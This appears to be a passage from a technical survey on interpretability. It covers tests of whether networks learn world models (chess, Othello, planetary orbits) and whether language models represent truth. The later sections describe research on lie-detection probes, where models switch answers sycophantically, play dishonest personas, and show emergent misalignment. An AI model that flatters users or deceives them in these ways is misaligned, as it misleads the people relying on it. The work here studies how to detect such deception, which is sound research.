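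Testing on new cases doesn't catch every translation that is too free. In the number-matching task the inputs are random, so practically all the test inputs were new, yet the translation for the untrained network still scored over 80%. The translation can't have memorized those answers, so it must have learned to compare the numbers itself. Tests on short lists also can't rule out a translation that reads positions correctly for up to a hundred moves and reverses them afterward. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* discusses the view that we may reasonably extend a pattern to unobserved cases if it involves natural properties and we have no evidence against doing so. On this view, we have more reason to extend "position" than "position until move 100, then its mirror image", but it would be better to test on longer lists.

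An untrained network is a useful baseline here, as it is for probes. If a translation scores as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence about what training did. This comparison catches the 80% that a test on new numbers misses. But subtracting the untrained score doesn't cleanly measure what the network learned, because training can make a match harder to find. In the experiment, the two smallest Pythia models matched the algorithm less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that training left the models' activations varying mostly in a few directions, which made the information harder to reach.

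The comparison also doesn't show which of several algorithms a trained network uses. To find out, the researcher has to fit the same kind of translation to two competing algorithms, such as the counting algorithm and the position algorithm, on swaps where they give different answers. If both score equally well, the translation is still too free to tell them apart.

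## Testing a model by what it does with long sequences and new tasks

Researchers can also tell two candidate algorithms apart without using the activations, by finding inputs on which the algorithms would behave differently and checking which behavior the network shows. This avoids mapping activations to an algorithm's variables, a step that can make the wrong algorithm appear to fit if the mapping is too flexible. However, the method works only if researchers test a behavior that differs between the algorithms, and the most common test, whether the next step is right, gives very little information about which algorithm the network uses.

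### Why a legal next move is weak evidence

The usual score is the share of a network's top predictions that are legal. On the five-position line, a network that always predicts "stay" gets 100%, because the walker can stay put anywhere. Training could easily produce such a network. In a long random walk, the walker spends 2/13 of its time at each end and 3/13 at each position in between, so 5/13 of all moves are "stay" and 4/13 each are L and R. A network that learned only these three frequencies would always predict "stay". So the perfect scores of the networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on this line don't rule out that those networks always predict "stay" too.

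The network's full probabilities are more informative than its top prediction alone. The network that ignores the position has an average surprise of 1.58 bits per move, compared with 1.40 for one that always has the position right. But even perfect probabilities for the next move don't show that the network distinguishes between positions 2, 3 and 4.

A longer continuation distinguishes 2 from 3. After a list that ends at 2, L L is illegal, because the first L takes the walker to 1 and the second would take it off the line. After a list that ends at 3, L L is legal. R R distinguishes 3 from 4 in the same way.

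The continuations have to get longer as the world grows. On a line with S positions, it takes min(k, S − k) moves to distinguish position k from position k + 1, since the quickest way is to walk toward the nearer end until one of the two walkers would fall off. On a line of 100 positions, it takes 50 moves to distinguish 50 from 51, and testing only the next move can't distinguish any of the 98 inner positions from one another.

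### Judging a network by whole continuations

The theory of formal languages has an exact version of this idea. Call two lists of moves equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. R and R R L are equivalent, since both end at 2. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a machine with finitely many states can recognize the legal lists exactly when the lists fall into finitely many equivalent groups, and the smallest such machine has one state for each group. On the line, the legal lists fall into five groups, one for each position (illegal lists make up a sixth). So someone who knew only which continuations are legal could work out that the walker's world has five states.

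*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases a set of measures on this theorem, for worlds that a finite machine can describe. By the theorem's standard, a network can fail in two ways. It may treat one state as several, for example by allowing L L after R R but not after R R R L, although both lists end at 3. Or it may treat different states as the same, for example by allowing L L after both R and R R, although the first ends at 2 and the second at 3.

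"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tested networks on games, logic puzzles and navigation. In all three areas the networks did well on existing tests for world models, but the paper's new measures showed their world models to be "far less coherent than they appear". Because of this incoherence, the networks could fail when used for a slightly different task.

Deciding which moves a network "allows" is awkward in such tests because the network gives every move at least some probability. If it gives L, an illegal move at position 1, a probability of 0.5% there, a 1% cutoff counts that as correct and a 0.1% cutoff counts it as a mistake. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call this cutoff ad hoc and propose a test that doesn't need one.

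### A chess opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity ask only whether a network is sound, meaning that it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that has a legal continuation. They don't require that it can produce every legal sequence. E. Mark Gold's 1967 work implies that no method can learn to do both from samples alone, even for simple languages, but later theory suggests that soundness is achievable.

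Soundness can be easy to satisfy. A network that always predicts "stay" on the line is sound. No chess move is legal in every position, so the test is more informative for chess.

The experiment used 24 networks trained on chess games, each with the design of GPT-2 and 86 million weights. There were six collections of games, three of random legal moves and three of games by strong players, chess programs or users of the website Lichess. Four networks were trained on each collection. One learned to predict the next move, and another to predict the whole set of legal moves. The other two learned the same tasks, one each, while also learning to report the board through a linear probe.

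In the test, a program plays White against the network, always legally, and succeeds if the network replies with an illegal move. Each game starts from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the network's own training data. The strongest program looks one move ahead. For each of its legal moves a, it computes the highest probability that the network would give to any illegal reply b, and then it plays the move for which that probability is highest:

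a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of M(b | game so far, a) ]

M is the probability the network assigns. For comparison, a much weaker program plays random legal moves. The table shows how often each program succeeded when the network chose among its four most likely options.

| Training games | Next-move training, random opponent | Next-move training, look-ahead opponent | Legal-set training, random opponent | Legal-set training, look-ahead opponent |
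|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Random, 2 million | 88.6% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| Random, 10 million | 70.3% | 95.8% | 90.3% | 97.4% |
| High-quality, 500,000 | 95.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Chess programs, 8 million | 32.6% | 78.7% | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 24.6% | 65.4% | 91.2% | 97.9% |

None of the 24 networks was sound, but those trained on the three largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

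Part of the gap arises because rare errors add up over a game. A network that plays legally 99.9% of the time and makes 70 moves in a game will make at least one illegal move in about 7% of games. When the next-move network trained on Lichess games always played its top move, the random opponent succeeded in 10.7% of games, not much more than this accumulation would predict. The look-ahead opponent succeeded in about 39%, far more than accumulation can explain.

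The 39% figure makes the network look better than it is, because those games started from familiar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity used random legal openings instead, the look-ahead opponent's success rate rose to 67% after ten random moves by each player, 79% after twenty and 86% after thirty. They suspect that a network trained on good games mostly returns to the kinds of positions it saw in training. Training on good games also makes it hard for a network to learn the difference between illegal moves and bad ones, since both are rare in those games.

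The figures for legal-set training need more care because many networks, especially those trained this way on large collections, suddenly became unreliable once a test game passed 150 moves. Balogh and Jelasity had left longer games out of the training data, and they conclude that these networks don't use an abstract board that is independent of game length. That may be right, but GPT-2 also learns a separate code for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the codes for places it didn't reach. A network with a good internal board could therefore fail there too. Failures before move 150 are much better evidence about whether a network has learned the rules of chess.

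### Boards that don't affect the moves

Linear probes can decode the chess board from these networks, but Balogh and Jelasity report that in most of the models the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next move.

- A program that chose moves to maximize the board probe's error was a weak opponent, sometimes weaker than one that played the network's own favorite moves.
- Training a network to report the board made almost no difference to its soundness.
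- For each network they compared two directions in the last layer's activations, the one that would most reduce the probe's error and the one that would most reduce the error in the next move. The two were almost exactly at right angles.
- When the board-confusing program did force an illegal move from a network trained on one of the three largest collections, that move was legal on the board the probe had read in only 2% to 19% of cases. So the probe usually had the board right and the network still chose a move that the board forbids.

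The last result is the most convincing, since it shows that a correct, readable board did not prevent illegal moves. The right angles are weaker evidence. Two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the result mainly shows that there is no strong link. All of these tests concern the last layer, where the only remaining step is to turn activations into probabilities. A network could use a board in its middle layers and no longer use it at the end. The successful edits to Othello networks changed activations at several layers, and Balogh and Jelasity made no edits, so the two results don't contradict each other.

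### How a network learns a new task

Long sequences test a network on the task it was trained for. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues instead looked at how a network learns something new. Many rules fit the same few examples, so any method that learns from them has to favor some ways of generalizing over others. These preferences are called its inductive bias. A physicist who knows Newton's laws generalizes from a handful of measurements in a way that fits those laws, and a network that contains a world model should likewise generalize in a way that fits the model.

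Their test, the inductive bias probe, isn't a probe in the sense used so far, since it changes the network. It works like this on the five-position line:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1. For example, positions 1 and 4 might get 1 and the others 0.
2. Take 100 lists of moves and label each by the position where it ends.
3. Fine-tune the network on these examples, meaning train it a little further so that it predicts the labels.
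4. Record its predictions for lists outside the 100.
5. Start again from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Nobody checks whether the predictions are right, because several ways of extending the examples may fit the world model. Instead, the researchers compare predictions for pairs of lists. Let φ(x) be the state at the end of list x and m_D(x) the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset D. Over random pairs and datasets,

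R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same prediction for lists that lead to the same state, such as R and R R L. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between different states. A network that sorted lists only by their legal next moves would score perfectly on R-IB but lower on D-IB, because it would always give positions 2, 3 and 4 the same prediction. Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

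Neither R-IB nor D-IB means much alone. A network that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so a perfect network gives matching labels to half of such pairs. A network that guesses at random does the same, so it can also have a D-IB near 1.

The table gives the scores of the five kinds of network on the line and on Othello, before and after training on moves. All but the transformer read the list one item at a time and carry a state forward.

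| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

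The networks scored higher on shorter lines. On Othello, training on 20 million games did not change the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB, although its top move was legal 99.9% of the time. For Othello, the researchers used only openings that contain the same moves in different orders, because otherwise a network could have scored well just by noticing which squares had been played.

They then looked for what the networks do generalize by. Among inputs with different states, predictions were more similar when the legal next moves were the same. This held for all five networks in both worlds. For the transformer on Othello, D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the other pairs. When they fine-tuned networks to report the whole board, the networks often made errors but recovered just enough of the board to give exactly the right legal moves.

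To test how much these scores matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three further questions about the Othello board, such as which color has more discs. Training on games helped every network on every question. On the question of which color has more discs, the transformer was 95.6% accurate, against 75.4% for an identical network that started from random weights. The networks had clearly learned something useful about the board, even where the inductive bias scores showed no gain.

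The researchers report that networks with better scores do better on such questions, citing correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, without signs, between performance and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). The published scores give negative correlations between the ratio and accuracy on the three questions (about −0.48, −0.66 and −0.96), so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. The main reason is the untrained RNN, whose nearly random predictions give it a D-IB of 0.990 and a ratio of almost 23, while the other networks' ratios are all below 5. R-IB alone does correlate with accuracy as expected, at about 0.5 to 0.8, though ten networks is a small sample. The ratio is best left out when the comparison includes untrained networks.

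### Orbits without forces

The same paper contains the most disputed result in this area. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, a description that predicts them very well. Newton explained them by a force that also explains other kinds of motion. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits ends up with anything like the state used in Newton's theory, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

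They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It received the planets' coordinates at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The network's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

For the inductive bias probe, the outputs were linear functions of Newton's state. The researchers compared the network's generalizations with those of a simple model that was given the true state. The network made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

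They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of gravity on a planet, using 9,000 two-body systems as examples. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so no network could work out the force from the orbit alone. To make up for this, they included two force values from each test orbit, so the network only had to account for the distance. Then they ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². On five samples of test data, the search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When run on the predictions of a simple model with access to the true state, it returned the correct formula every time.

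Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. The five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. The five formulas show that no short formula fits this function, so the search settles on a different bad fit each time. The network still clearly failed the test, and the simple model's success shows that the test could be passed.

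The researchers also tested three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models a planet's coordinates and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying that these were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other 440 values were poor as well.

### Did fine-tuning destroy what it was meant to measure?

Internò and colleagues argue that it did. They cite the earlier result that linear probes on the frozen network reached a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, while full fine-tuning reached 0.05. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's correlation was about −0.9, so its predicted force pointed roughly the wrong way.

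Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning left the network's early layers almost unchanged but altered the weights in the deeper ones by about 10%. The similarity between the deeper layers' activations before and after fine-tuning fell below 0.2, where 1 means identical representations. Speed and distance from the star became harder to read from the most heavily altered neurons, but mass did not. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data. Every star in it had the same mass, so the network could reduce its error without keeping the quantities that vary in general.

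Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In one study, networks trained on simulated supernovas predicted the explosions badly. A linear probe for internal energy on their frozen activations was off by 140% on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, which would have hidden the networks' failure to learn the physics.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning is a poor way to find out what a network already contains. It is weaker evidence against the original experiment, for several reasons:

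- The narrow data belongs to the test on our own solar system, which used eight orbits around one sun. The strange force laws came from fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.
- Vafa and colleagues tried learning rates (the size of each training step) up to 0.0005 and found 0.0002 best. Internò and colleagues list 0.001 for their fine-tuning, and larger steps do more damage.
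- The frozen probe had 10,000 examples from the broad training distribution to learn from, so it had both a gentler method and better data than the fine-tuned network.
- They give no score for an untrained network. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, but random weights can make a quantity easier to read than it is in the input.

In the Othello experiments, Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500. The transformer's R-IB fell from 0.775 to 0.714, with almost all of the drop in the first 50 steps. If fine-tuning had steadily destroyed what the model learned earlier, R-IB would have fallen more evenly. The Othello result may not apply to orbits, however.

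The "recovered" law is also less impressive than it sounds. The best formula Internò and colleagues found for the frozen probe's output is 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and their two simpler formulas have no inverse-square term. The probe's forces were off by 24.5% on average. For Uranus, the error was about 70% even though the correlation was about 0.8, because correlation ignores errors of scale.

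### Coordinate tokens and long memories

In a second reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the network that Vafa and colleagues released failed, and they look for the cause in its training. The network divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represents each bin by a list of numbers. These lists start out random, so neighboring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn during training which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to predict each bin's coordinate from its list with a linear function, they got an R² of only about 0.86. In this representation, points on a circular orbit fall into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

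To see what the map depends on, they trained small networks on one-dimensional waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the error of the map closely followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and making up for that takes about 2.2 times as much data. In larger experiments, the gains from extra data slowed markedly.

Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker" because computing a force requires the distance. But the released network predicts positions almost perfectly, so it must keep the information somewhere, and they concede that it might store its map nonlinearly. Internò and colleagues found that forces were hard to read in the early layers and became easier to read toward the tenth of the network's twelve layers. Both sets of measurements would fit a network whose map is poor at the input and better in deeper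 layers.

Part of the repair is to feed the network continuous coordinates instead of tokens, so it doesn't have to learn the map. By itself, this makes long predictions unstable, because small errors accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training teaches the network to correct for these errors. With the right amount of noise, the continuous version predicted better than the tokenized one at every amount of data tested.

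The third part is to shorten the context, the stretch of past positions that the network receives. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r is the position and a the acceleration. The first two terms continue in a straight line and the last one bends the path toward the star. Two positions are therefore enough if the network can compute the acceleration.

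The context length decided what linear probes could find:

| Context | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks with a long context seem to fit an ellipse to all their input and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. The shift to this method was gradual as context length increased. The long-context networks also predicted more accurately far ahead, so training for prediction does not favor computing forces over fitting a curve.

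This repair works on an easier problem, however. All of Liu and colleagues' orbits go around the same star, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position, and predicting the next position from the last two is almost the same as predicting the force. In the original data the star's mass varied, and a network would need at least three positions to infer it, because planets with the same position and velocity follow different curves around stars of different mass. The original sequences also started with a token for the time step, either a week or six months, and a network that sees only the last two positions would soon lose that information. Liu and colleagues use a single time step, which they mention as a simplification.

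### What is compatible, and what would settle the rest

Most of the claims can be true together. A linear probe may be able to estimate the force from information in a network, as Internò and colleagues found, even if the network does not rely on that information when it learns a new task, as Vafa and colleagues found. The reason may be that its long context led it to describe orbits as ellipses, as Liu and colleagues suggest. For a known star, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa, so Kepler's and Newton's states are equivalent descriptions.

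In the original test, the choice between equivalent descriptions makes no difference to the inductive bias probe on the line or in Othello. It can matter in the orbit experiment, where the outputs were linear functions of Newton's variables, so a network with complete information in Kepler's variables could still do badly.

Some of the disagreement is only about which scores count as recovering the law. Internò and colleagues count a correlation of 0.91, or an R² of at most 0.83, as recovering it, while Liu and colleagues consider an R² of about 0.9 for the force a partial success and reserve full success for 0.999.

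The disagreement is over why the network failed. The cause could be the way Vafa and colleagues adapted it or what it had learned before they started. To find out, someone could train a linear probe on the frozen released network, fine-tune the network gently with small steps, and repeat the original full fine-tuning, using the same varied examples each time. An untrained network should go through all three as a baseline. If gentle fine-tuning recovered the inverse-square law on stars outside the examples, the original measurement would have been at fault. If only the linear probe did well, the network would contain the information but not use it to generalize.

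Liu and colleagues tested their repaired networks only with linear probes. Running the inductive bias probe on a short-context and a long-context network would show whether a network learns differently when forces can be read from its activations. Erasing the force direction from the activations, and comparing the effect on the predicted orbit with that of erasing random directions, would show whether the network uses the force.

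The most direct test of whether a network uses Kepler's description or Newton's would rely on behavior alone, just as L L separates positions 2 and 3. Both descriptions predict the same future on undisturbed orbits, so accuracy there can't tell them apart. If the simulator gave the planet a sudden push halfway through the sequence, a network that computes the force from recent positions would need only a few steps to continue correctly along the new orbit, while one that fits an ellipse to its whole history would go wrong until the positions from before the push had dropped out of its context.

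## Telling truth from probability and from human opinion

A language model's activations may differ between true and false sentences because the model represents truth. They may also differ because true sentences are more probable as text, because the model would give them as answers, or because people would agree with them. Most sentences that anyone would think to test have all four properties or none, so a high probe score doesn't show which property the activations follow. Testing for truth requires sentences for which these explanations predict different results.

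### A direction from false to true

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama-2 models on simple sentences such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" or "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". To find where a model might store the truth of a sentence, they gave it two worked examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from a run where the city was Toronto. Apart from the city's name and the end of the prompt, the swaps that pushed the answer from FALSE toward TRUE were at the sentence's last word and full stop.

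They then computed the average activations of the true sentences and of the false ones, and took the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, tilts the probe's direction away from any other feature that overlaps with truth. That can help classification, but the tilted direction may work poorly for editing the model's representations.

In the models with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") were more than 95% accurate on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. The two topics have little in common except that the sentences are true or false.

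Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting the probability of the text. In the largest model, truth and text probability correlated at 0.85 for the city sentences and 0.95 for the Spanish ones. With "not" inserted, the correlations became −0.63 and −0.89, because the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the truth probes must have detected something other than probability.

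The editing results are less clear. The table gives the effect of adding a direction to false sentences or subtracting it from true ones. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model treated edited false sentences as true, or edited true ones as false, as confidently as it treated genuine examples.

| Probe trained on | Method | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
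|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction for probable text had a large effect even though it was useless for classifying many of the sets. The edited sentences were the plain Spanish ones, where truth and probability are hardest to separate, so running the same edits on the negated Spanish sentences would have been a better test. Marks and Tegmark also concede that simple, uncontroversial sentences can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

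### Probes that reverse on "not"

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that an earlier set of truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this failure depends on the layer being probed. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one.

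This could happen if a probe learned the product of two numbers, one that is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and another that is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product is +1 exactly when the city belongs to the country, so the probe would be right on every plain sentence and wrong on every negated one, as the early probes were.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along a direction that reverses with "not" and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction's share was about 0.38 and the other's was about 0.1. The shares were about equal at layer 12. By the middle layers, the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share, and the probes generalized well to negated sentences. A probe trained at layer 7 would therefore have scored nearly perfectly on plain sentences without tracking truth.

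### Searching without labels

Supervised probes also need labels, which are missing for the questions where a truth detector would be most useful. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by using a logical property of truth, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

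1. Take a yes-no question, write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and save the activations for both versions.
2. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word.
3. Fit a linear probe that turns each version into a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing

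L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, since otherwise a probe could output 0.5 for everything. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. When both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. These averages leave out a sixth model because it had already trained on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. The loss doesn't determine which group of answers is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

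They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had a large effect on only one model, whose answers fell in accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the researchers suspect that the unusual prompt threw the model off, and the gap may not show that the model knew answers it didn't give.

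The method's weakness is that properties other than truth also reverse with the answer. For any yes-no property of questions, such as whether a particular newspaper would answer "Yes", a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, has a loss of exactly 0. The loss therefore can't explain why the method finds truth rather than the newspaper's opinion. The likely reason is that truth is more prominent in the activations. The direction along which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most was 70.1% accurate, even without a consistency requirement.

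*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) says the method implicitly assumes that it will find the most prominent difference left after removing the one due to "Yes" and "No". The paper cites evidence that this difference need not be the model's knowledge. According to Marks and Tegmark, probes found this way also had trouble generalizing, much like the ones Levinstein and Herrmann criticized.

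### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to test whether a probe for one kind of truth works for others. They trained linear probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical behavior. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

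The probes failed on two further sets. For the first, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, barely better than guessing. Probes did better on the model before it was trained to be a chat assistant. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after. The researchers suggest that the training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods.

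These may not have been lies, however. A person who changes an answer after hearing that a mathematics PhD disagrees may have been persuaded. If the model's internal state had changed along with its answer, a truth probe would be right not to flag the answer.

In the second set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements were therefore labeled as lies, because they broke the user's expectation. A probe that followed only the facts would get these labels backward and score near 0. The probes scored about 0.55, so they followed neither the facts nor the expectation.

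Probes trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that the activations contain a general truth direction, but that conclusion is too strong. A probe that is right on both ordinary facts and a set with reversed labels can't be reading factual truth alone. A probe that sums several narrow directions would also work on every set it was trained on. It would be more informative to leave one kind of lie out of the training and then test on it, because a lie detector in real use will have to detect kinds of lie that nobody labelled.

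Probes have done badly in later tests of this sort. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published lie-detection probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona.

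### The probability of an answer

Marks and Tegmark separated truth from the probability of a piece of text. It is harder to separate truth from the probability that the model would give a particular answer in any wording. If 96 out of 128 sampled solutions to a problem end in 42, the model gives 42 a probability of about 0.75, though each solution's exact wording is extremely improbable. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, call the set of all texts that lead to one answer its "basin" and their total probability its "mass". They propose that probes for correctness, safety and bias mostly measure this mass.

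To test this, they trained probes on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, always labelling the correct one as correct. In one condition the model strongly favored the correct answer in every pair, and in the other it strongly favored the wrong one. They tested both sets of probes on the same new questions and compared them with choosing the answer whose text had the highest average log probability per token. Across four models and three datasets, the probes from the first condition beat this baseline in all twelve cases, and those from the second fell below it in all twelve. The labels marked correctness in both conditions, so the probes must have learned to predict them from the answer's probability.

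Another set of probes never saw a correct answer. These trained on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the target, and still picked correct answers on a set of 1,165 four-choice science questions:

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained on wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

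The baseline scores each answer's wording separately, whereas the probability masses come from showing the model all the options together. A probe can therefore beat the baseline without containing more information than the model's own choice.

Yu and colleagues got a similar result by editing Gemma-3-4B. They averaged the difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers and added this direction to the model. The edit helped whichever answer the model already preferred more than it helped the other, whether the preferred answer was correct or wrong.

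This is strong evidence that a probe meant to detect correctness can detect probability instead. It doesn't show that models have no representation of truth, because the answer a model would most probably give to a plain question is also our best evidence of what it represents as true. If the model is mistaken, even a perfect probe of its beliefs would favor the wrong answer. The model's most probable answer differs from the one it represents as true only when it has a reason to give an answer it represents as false.

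The reversal was also incomplete on mathematics problems. With a small Qwen model that reasoned step by step, the probe trained where the right answer was probable chose a correct solution for 78.7% of 188 test problems, and the probe trained where it was improbable did so for 70.7%. Some of that success may reflect something other than probability, such as signs of sound reasoning. But if most of a model's sampled solutions are right, any method of picking among them will often be right too.

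### Playing Darwin

Role-play can lead a model to say things it represents as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play fifteen characters from the past, including Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false ones on the same topics the character would have rejected. They then scored the statements with a truth probe, scaled so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

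They also presented the statements as the model's own, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often it defended them. In a separate test, they checked whether the model reasoned from the statements when answering a further question. The table compares three ways of changing the model by further training.

| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended when challenged | Reasoned from it |
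|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training from a written description of the character's worldview | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehavior that models can develop after training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice. Its row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it covers different falsehoods, with the probe shift measured on statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

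After training on 300 answers, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time but seldom defended the character's mistakes. The probe and the behavior agree here, which is better evidence than either alone. They also agree weakly on individual statements. The model defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

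The absolute scores, however, suggest that the probe may not measure truth alone. Old errors scored 0.43 after that training and only 0.05 less before it, so the probe already placed them more than a third of the way from ordinary falsehoods to truths. If it measured only truth, it should score claims that the ether exists near 0 in a model with a modern view of physics. Old errors may score higher because they are plausible and many respected people once wrote them. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may be tracking coherence or likelihood.

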